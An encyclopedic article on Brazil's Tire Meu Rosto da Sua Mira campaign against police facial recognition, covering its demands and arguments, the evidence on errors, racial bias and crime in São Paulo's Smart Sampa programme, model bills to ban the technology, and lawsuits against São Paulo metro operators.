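# Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira: Brazil's campaign to ban police facial recognition

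## Who runs the campaign and what it demands

Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Get My Face Out of Your Sight", meaning a gunsight) is a Brazilian civil-society campaign for a total ban on facial recognition in public security, the Brazilian constitution's term for policing and keeping public order. Facial recognition software turns an image of a face into a numerical template and compares it with stored templates. The campaign's supporters want the police to give up the technology permanently, however accurate it becomes. The campaign came out of Coalizão Direitos na Rede (the Rights on the Net Coalition), a network of digital-rights organizations, and went public in June 2022, when police in most Brazilian states already had facial recognition.

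### From camera to police stop

The campaign's main worry is live facial recognition, in which software checks the faces of passers-by against a watchlist of people the police are looking for as cameras film them. The lawyer Horrara Moreira (2022) outlines how Brazilian police use it in *Miniguia para juristas sobre o uso de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial*, a booklet for other lawyers. Cameras around a city film everyone who passes. The software picks out each face, measures its features and reduces them to a template, then scores how similar it is to the template of each person on the watchlist. When a score passes a set threshold, the system alerts officers, who go and stop the person.

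Light, angle and age change how a face looks on camera, so the software can only estimate how alike two faces are, not confirm that they belong to the same person. A lower threshold for declaring a match finds more wanted people but also flags more strangers. In an interview with the news outlet Brasil de Fato, Moreira asked who sets the threshold, and how closely a person must resemble a suspect before a stop becomes acceptable. Brazilian law did not settle these questions when she wrote the booklet. The LGPD, Brazil's General Data Protection Law of 2018, classes facial biometrics as sensitive data but leaves their use purely for public security to a separate law, which Congress had not passed.

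A technical note from Fundação Heinrich Böll (2024), the Brazilian office of a German political foundation, distinguishes verification from identification. Unlocking a phone with one's face is verification, because the phone compares the face with a single template that the owner chose to store. If the match fails, the owner types a code. Live facial recognition performs identification by comparing each passer-by's face with many others, although the passers-by have not enrolled in the system.

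The difference in scale also changes how many errors a given error rate produces. Suppose software wrongly matches two strangers once in ten million comparisons. A phone's owner will probably never notice. A police network that films 100,000 people a day and checks each against a watchlist of 10,000 makes a billion comparisons, so it wrongly identifies someone as a person on the watchlist about a hundred times a day. These figures are invented, but in any such system the number of comparisons is the number of people filmed multiplied by the size of the watchlist.

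The campaign also distinguishes facial recognition from photographic recognition, in which a witness or victim picks a suspect out of a police album, with or without software. Moreira calls photographic recognition one of the main causes of miscarriages of justice in Brazil, and blames false memories, suggestion by officers, thin regulation and poor training. The distinction is also tactically useful for a campaign addressing defence lawyers, because a lawyer who has seen clients imprisoned because of a bad photo album might well welcome a machine in its place. Moreira raises that possibility and rejects it.

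### Launch, coordination and signatories

The campaign's founding document is Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Carta aberta pelo banimento total do uso das tecnologias digitais* (2022), an open letter dated Brasília, 8 March 2022. The campaign launched publicly three months later at the Fórum Internet Brasil, a national conference on internet governance, after a decision by the coalition, according to Brasil de Fato (2023). On 20 June the coalition's executive secretariat emailed the letter to the Senate's commission of jurists on artificial intelligence and copied the ANPD, Brazil's national data protection authority.

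The letter has signatories but no named founders, and the closest thing to a parent body is the coalition, Coalizão Direitos na Rede. It had 52 member organizations in February 2023, according to the count it gave the justice minister (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2023). In a letter to election candidates, the coalition described the ban as one of its two large campaigns at the time, alongside one to regulate digital platforms. Brasil de Fato identified Moreira as the campaign's coordinator in December 2023. According to the credits of her booklet, she wrote the text, the campaign and the activist-training group Escola de Ativismo developed it collectively, the coalition published it, and the Böll foundation gave support.

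A much wider group has signed the campaign's open letter than runs the campaign. The English version, Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira's *Open Letter to Ban the Use of Digital Facial Recognition Technologies*, lists 58 organizations and several hundred individuals. Digital-rights groups are the largest bloc, among them Coding Rights, InternetLab and Access Now. Black organizations signed too, including AqualtuneLab and Blogueiras Negras, as did the consumer institute IDEC. Research centres include MediaLab.UFRJ at the federal university in Rio and CESeC, the Centre for Studies on Security and Citizenship, whose project O Panóptico tracks police facial recognition. Some less predictable signatories represent people who earn their living where the cameras are installed: an association of women street vendors and an informal workers' union, both from Recife, and an association of sex workers from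 the state of Pernambuco.

Signing commits an organization to little beyond the campaign's demands. The Tor Project, which develops anonymity software, and India's Internet Freedom Foundation both signed, but neither appears to help run the campaign. The distinction between signatories and the campaign itself is not entirely clear, however, because the November 2022 protest note against São Paulo's camera programme, Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira's *Nota de repúdio à Plataforma de Videomonitoramento Smart Sampa* (2022), was issued on behalf of everyone who subscribes to the campaign. Some allies have not signed, including the Black education movement Uneafro Brasil and the US-based Electronic Frontier Foundation. Both had joined other organizations in filing a complaint about the same programme, and the campaign sought public support for that complaint in March 2023.

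### The five demands

Within public security, the letter's signatories want:

1. Prohibition of facial recognition at every level of government, federal, state and municipal, including systems that a public body hires from a private company.
2. An end to every current project that uses it, even as a secondary function, and plans through which people whose rights it has violated can seek redress.
3. Published impact reports on each project from conception to shutdown, with spending, the number and characteristics of stops and arrests, and rates of false positives and false negatives. The ANPD should compel publication where necessary.
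4. Refusal by the private sector to promote such projects. Banks and cooperation agencies should not fund them, and companies should not supply the software.
5. Action by public defenders, public prosecutors and the ANPD in favour of a ban, from administrative inquiries to lawsuits.

The demand on companies and funders responds to how the technology has spread. According to Moreira, manufacturers donate equipment or sign cooperation agreements with a police force, and the free trial then becomes a contract worth millions of reais. A ban on purchasing alone would not stop the donations. The signatories also object that companies and governments cite commercial secrecy when outsiders ask what happens to the data.

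The proposed ban covers more than live cameras. The signatories also mention officers who run facial recognition on their phones during street stops, a practice that a law against live matching would not cover. The ban would not apply to airlines that board passengers by face, or to the social security institute when it checks that a pensioner is alive. It also excludes recognition by voice, gait or heart rate, which the signatories call serious but leave to other campaigns. The letter's opening closely follows the wording of Access Now's *Carta abierta para solicitar una prohibición global* (2021), an international appeal against facial recognition and other remote biometric recognition that enables mass or discriminatory surveillance. The Brazilian version is limited to facial recognition by the police because, its signatories explain, so many Brazilian states already use the technology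 and the press repeats claims of its effectiveness without question.

### Why a ban and not a moratorium

A moratorium would suspend police use until the technology or the law improved. Moreira told Brasil de Fato in 2023 that the United Nations had called for one. The letter's signatories reject a moratorium as too little, for two different reasons that they tend not to separate in the text.

One argument concerns errors and bias. The signatories cite British police trials in which, up to 2018, 98% of the faces flagged as fugitives were wrong. They add that algorithms can reproduce the prejudices of the people and surroundings that shaped them, and that software which sorts bodies by sex imposes a binary on trans people, in a country they describe as having the highest rate of murders of trans people. The argument's strength is that it can be checked against data. It also answers a police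 chief who says officers need modern tools, since a tool that mostly flags the wrong people is of little use to them. But if a supplier could show very low error rates, equal across skin colours and genders, the argument would lose most of its force, and until then a moratorium would address it as well as a ban. Moreira's booklet has this weakness when it concludes that the technology "in its current state of development" is not worth it, which allows that a later version might be.

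The other reason would apply even if the software made no mistakes. To find one wanted person, a live system has to process every face in the street, so it searches everyone without grounds for suspicion. The signatories say this constant, indiscriminate surveillance violates rights "in itself" and reverses the presumption of innocence. They also expect it to reduce attendance at demonstrations, because people may stay home if they know the police can identify each person in a crowd.

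On this view, greater accuracy makes matters worse. Training a system to recognize Black or trans faces more reliably also makes those groups easier to map and follow, and a government that wanted to persecute its opponents would find a more precise tool more useful. Even a perfect match shows only that this is the person on the list. If racist practices run through Brazil's criminal justice system, as the signatories maintain, flawless software would carry out that system's decisions faster.

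So this second argument would still apply if the software improved and error rates were equal. The signatories think it would apply even if the cameras were proven to help, because restricting the privacy of everyone who passes for the sake of isolated gains would be disproportionate. But that is a judgment about how to weigh privacy against those gains. Someone who cares more about catching a murderer, and less about passing unrecorded through a metro station, can accept all their facts and still disagree, and the letter contains little that would change that person's mind.

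The argument from mass surveillance is much weaker against narrow uses, which are neither constant nor indiscriminate. A judge might authorize live matching at one station for one afternoon, for three named suspects, with a system that immediately deletes every other face. Or a detective might compare a single still from a robbery with a database of mugshots. For such cases, the signatories rely on the claim that no technical or legal protection can fully eliminate the threat. That is surely true, but it is equally true of wiretaps and firearms, and few people conclude that the police should never have those. Even the October 2021 UN Human Rights Council resolution they cite in support warns, by their own summary, of facial recognition without proper safeguards, which is an argument for safeguards rather than a ban.

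Other civil-liberties groups have taken the question of conditions for police use more seriously. *De Olho nos Vigilantes* (2025), a set of principles from the International Network of Civil Liberties Organizations (INCLO), sets minimum requirements. One is that before a force deploys the technology in any new way, it must assess the effects on fundamental rights and whether the use is strictly necessary and proportionate. Setting such requirements assumes that rules can make some difference, though it does not amount to endorsing the technology.

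Moreira's best reply is specific to Brazil. She told Brasil de Fato that the coalition chose a ban because it saw no safe way to use the technology there, given the country's history and mass imprisonment. This claim is more modest than the letter's and easier to defend. It applies even to narrow uses, because it concerns what Brazilian police forces would do with a power that looks well restricted on paper. It also needs evidence about those forces, and it would weaken if they changed.

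### Persuading lawyers and the street

Moreira's December 2022 booklet for the campaign grew out of a workshop with members of Rio de Janeiro's public defender's office and other lawyers, which fits the campaign's demand that public defenders take up the cause. It explains the technology, collects cases of mistaken identification and discusses whether a facial match is good enough evidence for a criminal court. Anyone may copy or adapt it for non-commercial purposes.

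For everyone else, Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira offers a how-to guide. Supporters can download an editable slide deck for talks, Instagram filters, stencils, leaflets, a mask to wear at protests and posters to put up with flour paste. The most elaborate item is a set of twelve cards for group discussion. Participants complete the sentence on each card, then reconsider their answers as if they were richer, older or living in another city. The facilitator asks who is for and against police facial recognition at the beginning and end. A code on the back of the cards links to the open letter.

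On 22 May 2024, at the Computers, Privacy and Data Protection conference in Brussels, the US-based Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) gave the campaign its International Privacy Champion Award. EPIC (2024) cited the campaign's direct engagement with police and lawmakers, its open letters, its public education and its attention to racism. EPIC is itself an advocacy group, and the award recognises the campaign's effort more than its results.

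Reaching the people under the cameras has proved more difficult. *Para quais rostos as câmeras apontam* ("Which Faces Do the Cameras Point At") examined three Brazilian initiatives for a ban: Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira; #SaiDaMinhaCara, which works through model bills; and Sem Câmera na Minha Cara, a coalition formed, according to Brasil de Fato, to fight the city of Recife's plan for facial recognition cameras. The researchers analysed documents and campaign materials and interviewed members of all three. They found that the groups shared strategies and were in regular contact, but concentrated on digital mobilization. The main challenge they identified was talking with people who are rarely online, who are also among the main targets of surveillance in public spaces. They saw partnerships with neighbourhood organizations as the way to reach them. The Recife street vendors' signatures suggest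 that the campaign had some such ties from the start, though they don't show that it was talking with individual vendors.

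## Evidence on errors, racial bias and crime

Brazilian police forces publish little about how often their facial recognition is wrong, and most of the available information comes from organizations with a position in the dispute. Much of it comes from CESeC, which signed the campaign's open letter, and most of the remaining figures come from the city and state governments that bought the cameras.

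### How many people the cameras could reach

In May 2025 CESeC and the federal public defender's office, the Defensoria Pública da União (DPU), released a national survey of facial recognition in public security. Their summary slides, *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025), count 337 active projects, with 81 million Brazilians potentially under surveillance. The researchers gathered information from state governments between July and December 2024. *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (Rodrigues, 2025) reports that 23 of the 27 federal units replied, all except Amazonas, Maranhão, Paraíba and Sergipe. It also gives higher figures for April 2025, of 376 projects and nearly 83 million people, about 40% of the population.

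The number of facial recognition projects has kept rising. *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*, a set of slides by Pablo Nunes for the Chamber of Deputies dated 30 September 2025, gives figures of 442 projects and 87 million people. Nunes coordinates CESeC, whose project O Panóptico had counted only about 200 projects in December 2023, as Brasil de Fato reported at the time. Some of that growth may come from better counting, since O Panóptico relies on news reports, official gazettes, social media and freedom-of-information requests, and a project can run for a while before it appears in any of these.

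The word "potentially" is important in these totals. Projeto Panóptico's *Metodologia de Monitoramento* explains that the researchers add up the census population of every municipality where a system is in use or on trial in public places, counting each municipality once. A city with a few cameras at its bus station therefore adds all its residents to the total, including those who never go near the station, while visitors from elsewhere aren't counted. The project total also includes projects still out to tender, which are classed as "active". The figures are a fair guide to how far the technology has spread across Brazil, but they don't show how many faces the police scan.

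### The race of people arrested

Campaigners often cite a CESeC finding that about 90% of the people Brazilian police arrest through facial recognition are Black, a category that in Brazilian statistics includes people who describe themselves as black or brown. The finding is based on data from 2019. According to Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil*, CESeC found 184 such arrests that year, more than 90% of them of Black people, and 509 between 2019 and 2022. CESeC believes the real totals are much higher.

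The percentage comes from a small sample. CESeC's first published data covered 151 arrests from March to October 2019. Its researchers could establish the person's race, from a written report or a photograph, in only 42 of them, and 38 of those 42 people were Black. The 42 cases are also not a random sample, because police and reporters choose which arrests to describe and photograph. More than half of the 151 arrests took place in Bahia, where about four in five residents are Black, so a high share of Black people among those arrested there would be unsurprising even if police had arrested residents at random.

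Even a complete count would not show that the software is biased. The system can only find people who are on the watchlist, so if courts issue warrants disproportionately against Black defendants, the people arrested will be disproportionately Black even if the system is perfectly accurate. A city that installs cameras around bus terminals and street markets, but not in wealthy shopping districts, will mainly catch wanted people who go to those terminals and markets. Officers also decide which alerts to act on and how hard to question the people they stop.

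The arrests on these lists are also weak evidence of software bias, because most are presumably correct matches. Bias in the software would show up mainly in false alerts. Measuring it requires the rate of false alerts among Black and white passers-by who are not on the watchlist, which the arrest data do not include. The data fit better with the campaign's other argument, that accurate software would carry out a racist justice system's decisions faster.

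### What laboratory tests show

Laboratories can measure software bias directly because they know who is in every photograph. The best-known early study, Gender Shades (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. People often cite it as if it had tested matching faces to a watchlist, which is a different task.

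In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested how accurately 189 algorithms matched faces. Many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some groups as for others. Rates were high for African and East Asian faces, and generally higher for women than for men. CESeC and the DPU cite a range of 10 to 100 times for Black, indigenous and Asian people compared with white people, while Rodrigues reports that it applies "in some cases". NIST also found that the gap depended heavily on the algorithm, and that a few of the more accurate ones showed almost no gap when searching a database.

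More recent British tests also found that results depend on the product. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested the live system that police in London and South Wales use. At the recommended threshold, it found no statistically significant difference by ethnicity or sex. At lower thresholds, the system produced more false alerts for Black people. In December 2025 the British government published NPL's results for an older program, which police used to search a national database of custody photographs. At one setting, the program wrongly returned a match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women the rate was almost 10%.

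Nunes is right that bias persisted in 2025, though his slides name no study. A supplier who says that good software has largely solved the problem may also be right. The important questions for Brazil are which software a police force bought and which threshold it set. *Smart Sampa samba em seus erros* (Miguel, 2026) describes São Paulo's system as a "black box" and says that nobody can therefore tell whether it reproduces racist policing.

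Moreira, the campaign's coordinator, blames the training data, from which a program learns to tell faces apart. She told Expresso Carioca, in *Uso do reconhecimento facial preocupa entidades*, that any skew in this data affects accuracy and that companies do not disclose how they train their products. This is sound, but she is less convincing when she adds that a machine given more information about Black people may indicate that they commit more crimes. Face-matching software estimates whether two images show the same person and does not predict crime. More Black faces in the training data would normally reduce its errors on Black faces.

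### People stopped by mistake

CESeC has logged 24 cases between 2019 and April 2025 in which it says facial recognition failed. The best-known case is that of João Antônio Trindade Bastos, a 23-year-old Black personal trainer. In April 2024, during the final of the Sergipe state football championship in Aracaju, military police took him from the stands to a room, where they searched him roughly and made him answer questions to prove his identity. The officers told him only after checking his documents that the stadium's system had misidentified him as a fugitive, Rodrigues reports. Bastos described the episode on social media, and the state government suspended police use of the technology after the outcry that followed.

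Police in Aracaju also stopped a woman more than once at a festival after false alerts, though accounts differ on the number of times. Repeated stops reveal a weakness in how some forces handle mistakes. If a woman's face resembles a watchlist photograph closely enough to pass the threshold for an alert, it will probably do so again at the next camera, and clearing her name with one group of officers does not warn the next group.

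In São Paulo in 2025, police held an 80-year-old man for ten hours after a mistaken match. In Rio de Janeiro, officers removed a public servant from a conference on racial equality. At Rio's Bonsucesso station, they approached a man named Natan, who argued with them while a lawyer friend advised him from a distance. They showed him the photograph that had prompted the stop, which was of a man with a head wound, apparently inside a police station. They eventually accepted that Natan was someone else. When he asked why they had gone straight to him, they pointed to a camera across the station, Brasil de Fato reports.

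The usual safeguard is a human check. Experts quoted in *Forças de segurança pública expandem uso de inteligência artificial no Brasil* (Rebello, 2026) say police should not act on an alert until a trained operator has confirmed it. In the Bonsucesso case, a careful look at the photograph settled whether the match was correct, but only after the stop. An operator would not catch every error, because the software tends to confuse people who look alike, and an operator who sees mostly good matches may start approving them by habit.

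None of this evidence gives an error rate. Twenty-four cases in six years is few compared with thousands of arrests, but CESeC can log only the mistakes that become public, and many people whom officers briefly stop and release will tell only their families. CESeC and the DPU also state that more than half of Brazilian police stops prompted by facial recognition involved a mistaken identification. Rodrigues's account of this figure gives neither the number of stops nor the police forces involved, so it is hard to know how widely it applies.

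### How an accurate system can be mostly wrong

A facial recognition system can misidentify very few of the faces it scans and still be wrong in most of its alerts, because almost no one who walks past a police camera is wanted. In a hypothetical example, 100,000 people attend a street festival and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The system recognizes 90% of the people on the watchlist and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 18 wanted people and about 100 others, so about 85% of its alerts are false.

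Changing one number at a time shows what drives the result:

| Wanted people in a crowd of 100,000 | False alerts per innocent passer-by | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 18 | 100 | 85% |
| 2 | 0.1% | about 2 | 100 | 98% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 18 | 10 | 36% |

With only two wanted people present, 98% of the same software's alerts are false. London's results were very close to this. The open letter says that 98% of the faces British police systems flagged up to 2018 were wrong, which matches Metropolitan Police records that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained through freedom-of-information requests, in which 102 of 104 alerts were false. The figure is the share of alerts that were wrong, not the share of all scanned faces that the software misjudged. It is the rate that matters to a person about to be stopped, because it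 means the officer should have treated the alert as very likely false.

British results have improved a great deal since 2019, when University of Essex researchers who had observed the London trials could confirm only 8 of 42 matches as correct. A 2023 test by the National Physical Laboratory found that, with a watchlist of 10,000 people, about one passer-by in 6,000 would set off a false alert. In the invented festival crowd, that would mean about 17 false alerts alongside the 18 true ones. The Metropolitan Police later reported 10 false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, in operations that led to 962 arrests. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, which is worrying, though ten cases are too few to conclude much about the software.

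The campaign should stop using the 98% figure as evidence about the technology in general, because it comes from one force's early trials and a police chief who knows the later numbers can easily dismiss it. London's results do not transfer to Brazil either, because they depend on particular software, a high threshold, recent photographs and cameras that officers position for a few hours at a chosen spot. A Brazilian city that connects thousands of existing street cameras to an old set of warrant photographs could do much worse. Publishing the number of alerts and how many were false would show whether it does.

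### The authorities' case

Supporters of the cameras can point to a large number of arrests. São Paulo's city government runs a video-surveillance programme called Smart Sampa and displays a running count of arrests, known as the *prisômetro* ("prisonometer"), outside the monitoring centre. By October 2026 the programme had 50,000 cameras, had sent 3,629 fugitives back to prison and had helped police make 6,850 arrests of people caught in the act, according to the city government's announcement *Smart Sampa já mandou 3.629 foragidos de volta à prisão*.

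The city also uses the system to look for missing people. In November 2026 it announced that Smart Sampa had helped the municipal guard find 300 of them (Prefeitura de São Paulo, *Smart Sampa ajuda GCM a localizar 300 pessoas desaparecidas na capital*). One was a woman missing for ten days, whom the cameras identified in the east of the city (Veja São Paulo, *Mulher desaparecida há dez dias é reencontrada pela família em SP*, 2026). In August 2025 the city also advertised the programme as a way to protect women. Prefeitura de São Paulo (2025) credits it with answering more than 500 emergency calls from victims of domestic violence and with police action against more than 300 aggressors.

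Other states make similar claims. Bahia, which has used the technology since the end of 2018, had credited it with more than a thousand arrests by the end of 2023. In Rio, military police told a hearing at the state legislature that their 137 cameras had led to 330 arrests, Brasil de Fato reports. A major who helps run the system said regulation could help reduce its errors. The public seems to support the authorities. In Paraná, nine in ten people approve of artificial intelligence and video monitoring in policing, according to Rebello.

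These benefits are real, and the campaign's supporters would have to accept losing some of them. A camera may identify a fugitive wanted for murder whom the police stopped looking for years ago. The benefit of finding missing people is even harder to dismiss, because someone who is confused or unwell may carry no documents and be unable to give a name.

### What the official totals leave out

Most of São Paulo's arrests may have little to do with facial recognition. Arrests in the act make up about 65% of the October 2026 total, and an officer watching ordinary video can see a robbery in progress without identifying anyone. These arrests also account for most of the recent growth. In March 2026, Malay Mail (2026) reported 3,000 captured fugitives and nearly 4,000 people caught in the act. Over the next seven months, the number of fugitives rose by about 600 and the number caught in the act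 by nearly 3,000. A ban on facial recognition would still let the city keep cameras that only film.

Brazilian judges can jail people for not paying child support, so the fugitive total also includes fathers who owe it, each counted the same as a murderer. A breakdown by offence would let residents judge whether the programme mainly catches dangerous people.

The prisonometer does not show false alerts either, but the city addresses them in its transparency reports. The earliest, Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Relatório de Transparência*, covers the six months from 21 November 2024, when facial recognition began operating. It includes separate counts of people whom officers stopped and released on the spot, and people they took to a police station and then released. According to Prefeitura de São Paulo, the next edition sorts the station releases by cause: a warrant that the courts had failed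 to clear from the national database, an inconsistency in the person's records, or an error in the facial recognition itself.

These categories help correct a widely repeated claim. OECD's *AI Facial Recognition in Sao Paulo Leads to Mistaken Arrests* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the release of over 8% of Smart Sampa's detainees to identification errors. That figure probably covers all releases from police stations, including those of people who were correctly recognized but whose warrants were out of date. Being handcuffed over a warrant that a court forgot to cancel is no better for the person than being misidentified, and facial recognition makes it more likely by checking everyone against the list all day, but more accurate software would not prevent it. The 8% also excludes people whom officers stopped and released in the street, where many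 false alerts should end if officers check properly.

### Whether crime falls, and what the cameras cost

Arrest totals cannot show whether a city is safer. Police would have caught some fugitives anyway, at a traffic stop or when they renewed a document, and some crimes may move a few streets away. To estimate the cameras' effect, researchers need to know what would have happened without them.

CESeC studied the cameras' effect on crime in São Paulo using difference-in-differences, a method that takes the change in crime in places that received cameras and subtracts the change over the same period in comparable places that did not. Factors that affected both groups, such as the economy or a state-wide police operation, should cancel out, provided that crime in the two groups would have followed the same path without the cameras. Nunes reports that the study found no significant change in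 São Paulo's crime indicators from facial recognition cameras.

The city government reports a better result. Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Roubos recuam 36,2% desde 2023 e atingem menor índice histórico na capital* announced in December 2026 that robberies had fallen 36.2% since 2023 to their lowest level on record. The city credits investment in technology, a larger municipal guard and closer work between police forces. Both findings can be true, because robbery may have fallen just as much in places without the cameras, and the decline since 2023 includes many months before Smart Sampa's facial recognition was switched on in November 2024. Since the city credits several measures, its figure cannot isolate the effect of any of them.

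CESeC's result is better evidence on this point than a before-and-after comparison, but it has limits. "No significant change" can mean that the cameras have no effect, or that their effect is too small for the study to distinguish from normal variation in crime, and Nunes's slides give no margin of error. The study also dates from September 2025 at the latest, when the network was much smaller than it is now, and it comes from an organization that wants a ban. An independent evaluation using data from the city would be more informative than another year of prisonometer figures.

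Nunes says Smart Sampa costs R$10 million a month. Dividing the programme's total cost over the 23 months to October 2026 by the number of fugitives captured gives about R$63,000 each. This figure gives a sense of scale but overstates the cost of each capture, because the same money also pays for ordinary video surveillance.

O Panóptico attributes about R$600 million of spending in Bahia to facial recognition. That figure is hard to reconcile with the CESeC and DPU survey, which found at least R$160 million of public investment across the 23 federal units that replied, including Bahia. Perhaps the first figure includes the full value of long contracts for whole surveillance systems, and the second includes only the amounts that governments reported for facial recognition. Until someone explains the difference, dividing the R$600 million by the number of arrests in Bahia would not give a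 reliable cost per arrest.

Nunes's point about what else the money could buy holds without an exact total. Some of the Bahian towns that received facial recognition lack acceptable sanitation, and in a few, sanitation reaches fewer than 5% of homes. In Goiás, the investment went to towns where between 20% and 50% of public-school pupils have no internet access.

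## Local bills to ban the technology and lawsuits in São Paulo

Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira calls for a nationwide ban, but its allies have also sought more limited bans from states, cities and judges. The state and city bills came from #SaiDaMinhaCara ("Get Out of My Face"), a separate initiative started by four signatories of the campaign's open letter: CESeC, Coding Rights, Idec and MediaLab.UFRJ.

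### One model bill, many legislatures

Pablo Nunes of CESeC told Brasil de Fato that the groups wrote a model bill for states and cities, then asked legislators across the country who would file it. State deputy Dani Monteiro and city councillor Reimont filed the first versions in Rio de Janeiro on 8 December 2021. The main push came on 21 June 2022 and involved more than 50 legislators in 12 states and the Federal District, according to Coding Rights' *Legislators from all regions of Brazil present bills to ban facial recognition*. Its list names members of eight state-level assemblies and 17 city councils, plus one member of the federal Chamber of Deputies.

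Some legislators filed bills together, so there were fewer bills than sponsors. The sponsors of the first Rio bills and of the São Paulo state bill all came from left-wing parties (PSOL, the PT and the PCdoB), so Coding Rights overstates the breadth of support when it describes the initiative as a cross-party consensus. Bills with that backing need many votes from other parties to pass.

### What São Paulo's bill would forbid

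Three state deputies, Leci Brandão, Isa Penna and Érica Malunguinho, signed the São Paulo version, Assembleia Legislativa do Estado de São Paulo's *Projeto de Lei Nº 385, de 2022* (2022) (PL 385/2022). Article 2 defines facial recognition as automated or semi-automated processing of face images to identify, verify or categorize people. Article 3 bans the state from acquiring, receiving, keeping, developing, improving or using the technology, or using information derived from it.

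Under the ban, the state could not pay a company to run facial recognition, tell another body to use it on the state's behalf, or give a company information that helps it improve its product. The ban would apply with or without payment, so it would stop the donated equipment and free trials that Moreira describes.

The bill applies to every state department and state-owned company, and to private companies that run public services under concession, including the state's police forces, schools and metro. Nunes said the bills were aimed at public spaces, but this one would also stop a state office from checking a claimant's face against an identity photograph, a use the campaign does not target. To justify the broader ban, the sponsors cite Maria Eduarda, a Black trans student in the Federal District whose transport pass was blocked when a system failed to recognize her as its owner.

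The only exemptions are for scientific research and for state-owned phones and tablets that unlock with an employee's face. An agency that finds it has acquired the technology by accident must delete it within ten days and record what it did. Article 5 applies the same deadline to systems already in use, counting from "discovery of the fact", which makes little sense for cameras the state installed on purpose. The penalty clause contains a worse error. It sets a fine "in the amount of São Paulo", apparently because someone filled a blank in the model with the state's name instead of a sum. A bill before Recife's city council, the Câmara Municipal do Recife, has nearly the same clauses on accidental acquisition and unpaid equipment.

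The sponsors' best evidence comes from a 2019 street carnival in Feira de Santana, Bahia. Over four days the cameras captured more than 1.3 million faces and produced 903 alerts. By the sponsors' count, more than 96% of the alerts led to neither an executed warrant nor an arrest. Some of those alerts may have been correct, with the person gone before officers arrived. The figure is still more relevant to São Paulo than the London trials because it comes from ordinary police use in Brazil.

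### What became of the bills

PL 385/2022 appeared on the agenda of the São Paulo state legislature on 23 June 2022, the day after its sponsors signed it (Assembleia Legislativa do Estado de São Paulo, 2022). No bill from #SaiDaMinhaCara is known to have become law. According to *Revelando rostos, ocultando sujeitos*, by Fernandes, Branco and colleagues, the groups were still working to move the bills through the legislatures in 2023. Facial recognition has since reached every Brazilian state.

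Legislators have been more willing to authorize the technology than to ban it. The Federal District has allowed police facial recognition by law, with conditions, since 2020. On 19 February 2021, sixteen months before PL 385/2022 was introduced, São Paulo's Assembly passed PL 865/2019 to authorize facial recognition in the metro and on suburban trains. Artigo 19's *Carta Aberta sobre Projeto de Lei Nº 865/19* (2021) complained that deputies had rushed the bill through without consulting anyone, and asked for attention to the risks as Governor João Doria decided on it. In *Projeto de Lei Nº 580/2023*, the deputy Carla Morando (2023) proposed authorizing facial recognition cameras in state schools.

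The Rio Assembly later held a hearing on PL 2.476/24, which is much milder than Monteiro's bill and would require a data-protection impact report on police facial recognition. According to Brasil de Fato, the military police told the hearing that 10% of their facial recognition stops were false positives. An impact report would at least put such figures on the record, and it is much easier for a legislator to support than a ban. The campaign wants both, but a legislature that has passed the easier measure may feel it has dealt with the problem.

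### ViaQuatro and the faces of metro passengers

The campaign brought none of the main São Paulo lawsuits, and two of them predate its letter. Idec filed the earliest in 2018 against ViaQuatro, the private company that runs Line 4 of the São Paulo metro. ViaQuatro had installed advertising screens in seven stations, with cameras that estimated passengers' sex, age group and reaction to the adverts. Idec relied on consumer law, people's right to control their own image, and the protection of sensitive personal data. The state public defenders joined the case on Idec's side.

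An early injunction made ViaQuatro switch the cameras off and cover them with stickers. The company argued that it detected faces without recognizing anyone, stored no images and collected only statistics. In May 2021, Judge Patrícia Martins Conceição of the São Paulo state courts held that even detecting a face without identifying the person comes close to processing biometric data (Tribunal de Justiça do Estado de São Paulo, 2021). She also held that ViaQuatro had to prove what it did with the information and had not done so.

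Three individuals had sued ViaQuatro in a separate case and lost, and the company tried to use the expert report from that case as evidence against Idec. Conceição refused to allow it because Idec had never had the chance to question the expert.

The judge barred ViaQuatro from collecting passengers' images without their prior consent and awarded R$100,000 in collective damages, a thousandth of what Idec had asked for. Idec (2023) reports that the appeal court raised the award to R$500,000 on 10 May 2023 and that the company could still appeal.

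The ViaQuatro case was a clear win, but it helps little against police cameras. ViaQuatro was measuring passengers' reactions to adverts, so a judge could require it to get their consent first. Police looking for fugitives cannot ask for consent, and they have a public purpose that an advertiser lacks.

### The state-run metro

The lawsuit against Companhia do Metropolitano de São Paulo, the state company that runs several other metro lines, was more closely related to policing. The state and federal public defenders, Idec, the media-rights group Intervozes and Artigo 19 filed it on 3 March 2022, five days before the date on the campaign's letter. They had already obtained information about the company's new surveillance system through a separate court action. Four million people use the metro each day, according to Intervozes' *Lawsuit calls for a ban on the use of facial recognition technologies*.

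In their petition, Defensoria Pública do Estado de São Paulo (2022) and the other claimants argued that the metro was processing biometric data without consent, a valid legal basis or a risk assessment. They also invoked the constitutional rights to privacy and equality, consumer law and the stricter rules for children's data. They asked for a permanent ban on mass facial recognition in the metro and about R$42.3 million in collective damages.

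On 22 March Judge Cynthia Thomé partly granted their request. Her order (Tribunal de Justiça do Estado de São Paulo, 2022) let the company install the equipment but not run facial recognition on passengers. The contract was already in force and the metro had spent heavily, so she thought stopping the installation could cause irreversible losses. However, the tender documents did not explain the purpose of the facial recognition or the conditions under which the metro would use it.

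The metro replied that most of the processing would serve public security, which is largely exempt from the LGPD. Thomé answered that nothing had been formalized and that use by public authorities was so far "mere conjecture". This reasoning was enough for an injunction, but the claimants' data-protection argument had a weakness. If the metro had signed an agreement with the police and produced a proper impact report, it would have had a stronger claim to the exemption, and the claimants would have had to rely more on the constitution.

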